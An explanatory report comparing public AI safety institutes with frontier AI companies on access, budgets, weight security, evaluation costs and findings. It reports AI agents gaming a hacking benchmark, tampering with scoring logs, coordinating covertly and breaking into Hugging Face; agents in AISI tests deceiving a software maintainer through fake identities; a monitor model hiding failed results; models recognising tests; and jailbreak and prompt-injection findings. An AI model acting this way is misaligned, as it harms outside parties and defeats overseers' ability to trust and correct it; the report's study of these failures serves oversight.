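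The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* offers evidence that cooperation brings deep access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work, which helped it find weaknesses that the companies could then fix. So far, voluntary cooperation has produced more practical testing of unreleased models than European law has. This comparison somewhat favours voluntary access, which has had three years to develop, whereas the EU could not enforce its powers until August 2026.

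There is also some evidence against the charge of softness. In August 2026 AISI published its report on the Mythos 5 incident, which embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month later, but the White House's policy is enough to explain that, and in October the company and AISI published separate investigations of the incident at the same time. Their relationship evidently survived the report. But one case cannot show what AISI might have left out of other reports, and this incident was harder to keep quiet because AISI's own test design partly caused it.

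Two changes to the agreements would lessen the worry without new laws. An institute could insist on the right to publish its main conclusions after a fixed period, leaving out dangerous details. Each company could also promise to announce when it withholds a model from the institute, and why. A company could still refuse access after a critical report, but it would have to explain the refusal to its customers and to Parliament or Congress.

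### Models that never leave the company

Testing before release applies only to models that a company plans to release. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has no launch to postpone, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Yet it may be the company's most capable model, and the company may be using it to build the next one.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examines what could happen if AI systems take over more of AI research. Dangerous abilities might appear faster than anyone can prepare defences. Companies might find it harder to supervise their systems, and a company that kept its best models to itself could gain a large advantage over everyone else. Fist and colleagues admit these risks are hard to evaluate, partly because the companies hold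 most of the evidence.

They list the information that would help, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, how often a person reviews the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The last figure would be especially useful to an institute that forecasts threats. If the institute knew that internal models were usually five months ahead, it could begin preparing hospitals and banks before a new ability reached the public.

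American law requires companies to disclose hardly any of this. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to collect some information privately. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use, but require nothing specific about automated research. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model used inside the company had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

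The rules have begun to change. The Straits Times reports that President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up AI research. This would give early warning, because the company would have to report the ability before it caused harm, but the company itself would judge whether the model had shown it.

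Some companies already voluntarily give outside testers access to models before the public gets them. The US centre has evaluated unreleased models, which may include a few that companies did not plan to release, although NIST does not specify. In a memorandum with Britain, Google DeepMind promises to share "indicators of accelerating AI progress" with AISI. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that unnamed outside testers had finished their work before the company used a model widely internally. If xAI's account is accurate, testing before wide internal use is practical.

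Fist and colleagues want to go further by placing the US centre's staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal uses of AI and attitudes to risk. These officials could begin work before a release was scheduled, and they might hear of a problem long before it appeared in a formal report. But they would have to be strong-minded, because people who share an office with engineers for years may come to see risks as the engineers do. Rival companies would also worry about officials taking information from one firm to the next. Fixed postings of a year or so, with a ban on moving directly to a competitor, would reduce both problems, though officials would have less time to learn how each company works.

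### What it would take to hold the weights

An institute could depend less on developers by keeping its own copies of their models' weights. A developer could not then cut off access after a disagreement, and scientists could return to an old model when a new danger was discovered. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model without supervision and remove its safeguards, and an institute that held weights from five companies would be a more attractive target for theft than any one of those companies.

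RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, though not criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, members of the report's team write that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against those states.

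A state could attack by exploiting software flaws that nobody else has found, bribing or threatening an employee, or tampering with a chip before delivery. Defences therefore have to include checked software, tamper-resistant hardware, vetted staff, guarded buildings, and regular exercises in which the government's own hackers try to break in.

Limiting how much data can be sent out of the building is one of the simpler ways to protect a model's weights, and it works because the weights are large files. If a hypothetical model took up two terabytes and the outgoing line carried only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to send it all. Testers could still receive the model's written answers, which are tiny by comparison. The limit would not stop a person from walking out with a storage drive, so the building and its staff need equal protection.

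The essay estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, hundreds of times AISI's yearly budget. The government would own them, and a public-private partnership would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories. A feasibility study would come first, followed by small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be too dangerous to leave where it was.

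A public institute does not need a secure site for most of its work, because developers can let it study a model's internal workings while the weights stay on their own servers. A secure site is easier to justify for testing models on nuclear topics, where neither the questions nor the answers can leave a classified network, and for long studies that a company might interrupt. Fist and colleagues suggest that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the US centre and suitable FFRDCs first agree on how to protect weights and then build a prototype in a government facility. Any institute would be unwise to ask for permanent copies of the weights before then.

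## How do their mandates, money, staff and computing compare with those of private AI companies?

Before a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, its own staff test it against a safety framework that the company wrote and can change. The framework describes which capabilities the company would consider dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. The safety team reports its results, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. The company is therefore judging its own work, and it earns money if the model passes.

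A public institute earns nothing from releasing a model and looks at models from many companies, but it has to persuade others to act. The AI Security Institute advises governments, and it says its close work with AI companies lets it support their safety decisions.

### Who can stop a release?

A company's leaders can cancel a model's release in an afternoon, without a law or a court order. At Anthropic this power rests largely with the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's disclosures to investors before it sold shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that will run the company once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body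 but not an AI safety body, so a safety team that lost an argument with the founders probably couldn't expect the trust to take its side.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. AISI studies the same ability as a possible danger. Anthropic's safety staff therefore have to assess the risk of something their employer believes it needs to survive. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to check their assessment, though it does not mean the assessment will be wrong.

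None of AISI, the US centre or METR, the private non-profit evaluator, can cancel a model's release. British ministers have no clear power to stop a release, but the US Commerce Department has used export controls to take models off the market.

The US centre also does work that has little to do with AI's dangers. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas: helping AI spread through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly covers the dangers of an American company's product, and an AI company could support all five areas for commercial reasons. However, the list understates the centre's safety work, since the centre also tests American models.

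### Budgets, staff and computing

| Organisation | Money | Technical staff | Computing | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute (AISI) | £66 million a year (June 2026), before the £120 million announced in October | More than 100 (June 2026) | Priority access to a shared public programme worth over £1.5 billion (June 2026) | No |
| US centre | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | — | — | No |
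| OpenAI | About $34 billion in operating costs (2025) | — | Over $10 billion of research costs linked to Microsoft's services (2025) | Its own models only |
| Anthropic | About $17.5 billion in operating costs (third quarter of 2026) | — | Plans to spend up to $567 billion (October 2026) | Its own models only |
| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | Its own models only |
| METR | — | — | — | No |

A dash means the table has no figure, though the organisation may have published one. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News calls the US centre "tiny" but gives no headcount.

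The $10 million that Congress set aside for the centre by name is a maximum, not a guaranteed sum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000".

The OpenAI figure combines about $13 billion of revenue with an operating loss of $20.92 billion, both from RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to 13 bln but losses continue to mount*. For Anthropic, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic presumably records the partners' share as a cost, which would make its spending look larger than it would under OpenAI's method.

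Computing is the hardest item to compare. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is based on the company's filing. Mowshowitz used the same filing but puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even $567 billion is almost 300 times the value of the British programme, but it must cover many years, since it is over 30 times the company's total costs in the third quarter. Much of the equipment will presumably serve customers. An institute that only tests finished models can often run them on the developer's computers. Institutes need their own machines mainly for research that changes a model, such as retraining one to see whether a hidden behaviour survives.

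### OpenAI's costs by the hour

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion.

*$10.0 billion + $10.9 billion = $20.9 billion in adjusted costs*

*$20.9 billion ÷ 2,208 hours = about $9.5 million an hour*

At that rate, the US centre's annual $10 million would cover about an hour of OpenAI's spending. AISI's £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, would cover about nine hours.

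These inputs come from press reports, because OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts. Dina traces the revenue to reports by The Information and Bloomberg, and the loss to investor documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) shows that the loss follows from an adjusted margin of minus 109% on that revenue. An error in the revenue would therefore also affect the loss, but a small one would barely change the hourly cost. If revenue was really $9.8 billion, costs were $9.3 million an hour.

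The "adjusted" figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff as part of their pay. These shares cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s report. With them included, OpenAI cost about $10.6 million an hour, and the US centre's budget would last 56 minutes.

An hourly figure based on cash rather than costs would also be smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 but used only about $3.7 billion in cash.

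OpenAI's total spending is perhaps an unfair comparison, since no institute has to run ChatGPT or pay for advertising. On research and development alone, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion in 2025, or $2.2 million an hour. The US centre's budget would cover about four and a half hours of that, and AISI's about 39 hours. In 2024, when OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research, the US centre's $10 million would have covered more than 11 hours. Comparing the institutes' budgets with OpenAI's spending on safety tests would be fairer still, but none of these reports separates that spending from other research.

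### Does the gap matter?

Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, so the hourly figures do not show that the institutes are too small. Similarly, food inspectors need enough money to inspect properly, but they don't need budgets as large as the supermarkets'.

Inspecting a model properly is getting more expensive, though. In early July 2026, AISI published a briefing on what happens when evaluators save money by stopping a test early. AI agents work in steps, writing commands, reading the results and trying again. Each step uses tokens, and a model that reaches the evaluator's token limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

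McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the briefing, explain how they tested this. For hacking, they used results that AISI had already collected from two kinds of test:

- **Separate hacking tasks:** ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each attempted 71 tasks five times. In each task a model proved that it had broken into a practice system by finding a hidden piece of text. The limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times AISI's earlier limit of 2.5 million.
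- **A whole network:** five models attempted a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 stages and would take an expert about 20 hours. The limit was 100 million tokens.

They also ran six models on software engineering, mathematics, medical questions and difficult academic questions, comparing attempts with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. In the hacking tests, the models always got feedback on whether they had succeeded, which is realistic enough because a real attacker can tell when an attack has worked.

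Models performed considerably better at hacking with larger token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the 71 separate tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

The token limit also affected AISI's main measure of progress, the time horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and that of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14.

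Newer models gained the most from extra tokens, so the low limit also made progress look slower than it was. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If task lengths double every 4.7 months at the low limit, as AISI estimated in February, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. Task lengths would then grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison. But an error of that size would badly mislead a hospital deciding how soon to replace its old software.

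In both hacking and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that resemble a real attack.

The new figures also have weaknesses. Very few of AISI's separate tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so there is little direct evidence for the 14-hour estimate. The Last Ones is only one network. On the separate tasks, the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens, so the results at 50 million tokens understate what they can do.

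By contrast, doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes in the international network's test of July 2025. The results are compatible because models have changed. AISI reported in March 2026 that older models tended to get stuck however many tokens they had. Since November 2025, leading models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A test with a low token limit that was good enough in early 2025 could therefore become misleading within a year, even if it stayed the same.

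Not every test has to be expensive. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%, but on medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, so tests that use written questions about viruses may remain cheap to run.

### What a thorough test would cost

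Suppose a million tokens cost $2, a price invented for illustration. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would then cost at most about $1,800 per model under the old limit and $35,500 under the new one. Even the US centre could afford the higher amount many times a year.

The next generation of tests could be much more expensive. AISI points to a test by the research group Epoch, in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would take an engineer weeks. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 71 tasks of that size would cost up to $710,000 per model, and 14 such evaluations would use up the US centre's budget. AISI could pay for several of these evaluations, but not for one of every new model from every developer.

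Institutes can reduce the cost of testing. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, which keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are already precise enough. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and to work out the smallest budget that gives a trustworthy answer. Prediction is riskier, since it could miss what an institute most needs to catch, a new model that makes unusually good use of a large budget. Falling prices will also make testing cheaper, though they will help attackers equally.

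Testing a model's hacking skills requires paying for experts' time as well as tokens. In July 2026, The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* relayed a report by Axios that leading models were outpacing these tests. Testers have to write harder ones and pay experts to attempt them to learn how long they take a person. If five experts each attempted 70 tasks of 20 hours, they would need 7,000 hours, about four years of one person's working time. AI companies and security firms want to hire the same experts.

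### The pay gap

The gap in budgets directly affects recruitment because the institutes and the companies compete for the same few people. According to a comparison by the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. If the cap were a round $200,000, a new PhD would earn $400,000 and a senior researcher at least $1 million. At those rates, the US centre's whole budget would pay ten senior researchers and leave nothing for computers.

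Much of the difference in pay comes from shares, which a government cannot offer. OpenAI gave its staff $2.6 billion in shares in one quarter, which is 260 times the US centre's annual funding.

Shares also make it harder to hire people who already have them. An evaluator who owns part of OpenAI would profit from a favourable report on its models, so a government would normally want that person to sell first. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq, which Dina dates to mid-November 2026, should make selling easier for its staff. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its staff may have fewer chances to sell.

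Public bodies do not have to match these salaries to attract good people. The federation reports that many leading researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower pay because companies restrict what they may study and publish. A public laboratory could offer similar freedom, as well as important problems and a sense of public service. A contractor-run laboratory could also pay more than the civil service. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. At that cost per person, $10 million would support about 54 people.

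AISI is the best evidence that such attractions work, since it has hired its technical staff on civil-service terms. It can also offer them inside knowledge of how companies develop their models, which no university can match. But companies pay much more, which encourages staff to stay only briefly, and a tester who plans to return to industry in two years may not want to annoy a likely employer.

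The US centre is in a weaker position to recruit because it has largely stopped publishing its research. This removes one of the main reasons to apply for scientists who would take a pay cut of half or more to do open work in the public interest.

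## What have the institutes found, and did their warnings come in time?

Most of the evidence about what public institutes can discover comes from Britain's AISI, because the US centre publishes far less and largely stopped releasing its assessments in June 2026. AISI has measured models' abilities well and has noticed some important trends early. In May 2026, for example, it explained why AI agents were likely to become harder to oversee. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face.

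### What AISI has measured

In December 2025 AISI summarised its first two years of tests in the Frontier AI Trends Report. In early 2024, models could complete just over a tenth of the hacking tasks that AISI considered suitable for an apprentice. By late 2025 they completed half on average, and that year AISI tested the first model that could finish tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience. AISI also tested simplified versions of the steps a system would need to copy itself to another computer. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

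AISI's staff tested safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of dangerous questions. They found one in every system they tried. But for biological questions, the search took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A seven-hour search wouldn't stop a determined expert, but many amateurs would give up. The difference also shows other developers that much better protection is possible.

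AISI has also studied political persuasion among ordinary users. Its experiment, published in *Science*, involved about 77,000 British adults, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which corrected many people's expectation that personal data would be the main danger. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

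AISI's most useful warning came from its tests of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. In April an early version became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 stages, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ministers passed the warning on to businesses within days.

The AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models, such as the Chinese GLM-5.2, trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. By that estimate, those businesses had until sometime between August and November before attackers could download a model similar to Mythos.

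The events of that autumn loosely fit this estimate. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One of them forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. But investigators may now be looking harder for signs of AI, and attackers can also use commercial models.

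In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The attack on the department is consistent with that judgement. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, but people may still have done much of the work. The centre has nonetheless told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

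### The American tests of Chinese models

The US centre's best-known assessment is of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anybody can download. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

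In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working on.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented this as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some developers of open models objected that the centre had found weak defences but no backdoor or secret transmission of data, so it had not shown that the models were hostile. That objection is fair. The age of the models also matters, because the DeepSeek model used for the two security results was more than two months older than GPT-5.

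The jailbreak figure is less informative about misuse than it seems, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, whether the model is Chinese or American. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has public weights, so it is the fairest comparison. The result on hidden instructions matters much more to a business, because an attacker could use the weakness against an honest customer who has given an agent access to email.

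Later in 2025 the centre assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but behind the leading American ones. It also assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to NIST. A ranking of American and Chinese models helps someone choosing a product or following the competition between the two countries. A hospital instead needs to know how many months it has before criminals can download a given ability, and the comparison from AISI's own test of GLM-5.2 shows this directly.

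Chinese models with public weights also let institutes check one another's work, since all of them can study the same files. If the US centre and AISI disagreed about GLM-5.2, other scientists could repeat both tests, which they cannot do for an unreleased version of Mythos.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept it away from the others and from the outside world. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, describes what happened between 7 and 13 July:

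1. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task.
2. They spent several days working out how to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.
3. About 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorised to help one another.
4. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At least one agent refused to take part after noting that another seemed to have uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face.

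Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. It learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog. So OpenAI missed several days of coordinated misbehaviour on its own computers, even though it had all the records. This weakens the argument that companies will see dangers first because they know their models best, since they can miss evidence they already hold if nobody looks at it.

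METR investigated at OpenAI's request. No public institute could have required an investigation, because AISI and the US centre had no legal powers and the EU AI Office could not use its own until 2 August. By August AISI would also have been an awkward choice, since it was investigating similar behaviour in its own tests. METR had staff who knew how to study agents, and OpenAI could let them in without involving a government.

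The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another private non-profit, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. One person reading a message a minute would need about 146 eight-hour days to read all 70,000 messages, and the three had 18 days between them, so they must have relied on searches, samples or AI for much of the material. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the events, which is quick for an investigation of this size.

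OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. That is reassuring about 7 to 13 July, but for the periods before and after, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page account.

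One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and thought a law should require this for serious incidents if companies would not agree. METR could not decide what was relevant, as the transport board does, however honest and skilled its staff were. A public institute that depended on an invitation would have had the same problem.

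### Had anyone in government seen it coming?

AISI had come close to warning of an incident like the one in July. Its May 2026 paper, *Loss of Oversight*, described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. The Trends Report had already documented AI systems' growing skill at hacking and at some of the steps involved in escaping control. Together, these findings made such an incident much less surprising than it would have been a year earlier.

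But a developer who is warned that oversight will weaken still doesn't know to look for a secret message board, or when the trouble will start. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the May paper, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor had weakened, as AISI had predicted, and that some had weakened faster than it anticipated.

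The May warning also failed to prevent an accident at AISI itself. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems and traced it to the hacking test in which Mythos 5, with internet access and no cyber safeguards, had acted against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents did this in 10 of the test's 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

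In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It made up several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI as saying it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

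Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Other agents found the messages and acted on them. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, what happened at OpenAI. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unauthorised action in AISI's tests, but agents from two companies took such action, so the general problem does not seem to come from one developer's training methods.

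AISI had made some avoidable mistakes. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and its monitoring could not follow a test while it was running. It was well placed to think of these precautions, because it had published a paper on losing oversight two months earlier. The task was also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods.

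The AI Security Institute then acted much as one would want a company to act. It disclosed the incident within about a week, published a technical report and paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, and most testing could then resume.

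The pause covered September, when Anthropic was also withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI at the White House's request. Even if AISI had received the model, it could not have run its most realistic hacking tests straight away. The pause and the dispute over access therefore both weakened the government's ability to warn businesses about new hacking tools.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about a danger that is harder to test for. AI companies are using their models to build the next ones. The institute's *Technical primer*, published the following day, calls this "AI R&D automation" and describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. If the process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement.

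De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that no known method makes a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

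Much of their evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and ai-monitor list the main figures:

| Finding | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI | How much of that work is useful |
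| Agents complete almost half of these research tasks, which take several hours, without human help | OpenAI | How important the tasks are |
| The agents' work in September was worth about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares | OpenAI | Whether the price of the work reflects its value |
| AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic | What counts as leading |
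| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using internal data | How much of the change is due to AI |

The growth in these figures is more convincing than their levels. A company could define "leading" generously, but if it used the same definition in February and August, a great deal changed in those six months. The figures still measure activity rather than progress. Six days of agents' work does not produce six times as many discoveries if researchers must discard most of it, or if the experiments all have to wait for the same computers.

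METR's estimate is meant to measure progress itself, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with it. Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors welcome claims that a company's progress is accelerating. Salvaggio also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

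According to Salvaggio, METR found that Anthropic's test scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress was twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. That would be a large effect, but the estimate rests on test scores and on material that other scientists cannot examine, so AISI's readers have to take the best independent number in the letter largely on trust.

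The evidence about oversight is stronger, partly because AISI collected some of it. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on an internal platform, according to ai-monitor's account of the letter. Automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. This is less alarming if staff read the most worrying cases, but they then depend on another AI system to select them.

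AISI tested how well a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, detects violations of safety rules in records of other agents' work. Astra missed 19% of the known violations. When AISI also showed it the agents' written reasoning, it missed 51%. This is surprising because developers have counted on such reasoning to make agents easier to supervise. Astra may have missed more because an agent's own account of why it broke a rule makes the violation look sensible. Astra also hid failed results from reviewers during AISI's evaluation.

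These results concern one model, and a different monitor might do better. But they are a good reason not to assume that AI can supervise AI, an assumption that a company with 30,000 agents is already making. The AI Security Institute is more cautious about self-improvement in its primer, noting that people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

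De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted by Self, 2026, in *Burnham*). An institute that waits for proof may therefore warn too late. De Zoete and Burnikell instead warned on incomplete evidence and accepted that they might be wrong.

### What the government did next

Burnham acted quickly. On 30 November he asked AISI to publish the letter, read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He read out the words about uncertainty, unlike the ministers who wrote to businesses about Mythos in April. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), omitted those words and described the world as approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

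Burnham also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact based on his four principles. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations.

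Some of what the government announced that day had causes other than the letter. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils came from the Budget. The review of government departments' cyber defences followed the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Cabinet committee and the new international priority are more likely to have resulted from the letter, though Burnham had also been hearing AISI's views in person.

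This is the clearest case of a public institute's warning changing government policy, but the change is in what the Prime Minister pays attention to. The warning has not yet led to a change in a model, a delayed release or new powers for AISI. Burnham asked the companies to be open and responsible, but they remain free to refuse. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

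The May paper on oversight, by contrast, had described a similar problem six months earlier, but OpenAI still failed to notice hundreds of agents working together, and AISI itself did not introduce monitoring during tests until one had gone wrong. The November letter had three advantages: there were real incidents to cite, it went directly to someone with power, and a government department had just been attacked. Institutes can arrange only the direct access for themselves, which is a reason to value AISI's access to the Prime Minister despite the conflicts of interest it brings.

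### When a model suspects a test

All these findings depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. In 85% of AISI's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested, although, according to ai-monitor, AISI had tried to disguise the tests.

A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. But suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks the rules in 10% of situations it thinks are real and in 1% of those it thinks are tests. If it suspects 85% of the tests, the testers will see:

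*85% × 1% + 15% × 10% = 2.35%*

The testers would report a rate of about 2%, while customers using the model for real work could face a rate of 10%. The testers could look only at the runs in which the model didn't say it suspected a test, but it might have suspected one without saying so. A company could also train a model to stop mentioning tests, which would make the results look better and the problem harder to see.

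This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model cannot complete a 32-stage attack by pretending, so AISI's results on Mythos give a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model suspected it was being tested, it could distort those results only by deliberately doing badly. Institutes should therefore be more confident when they report that a model is dangerous than when they report that it is well behaved.

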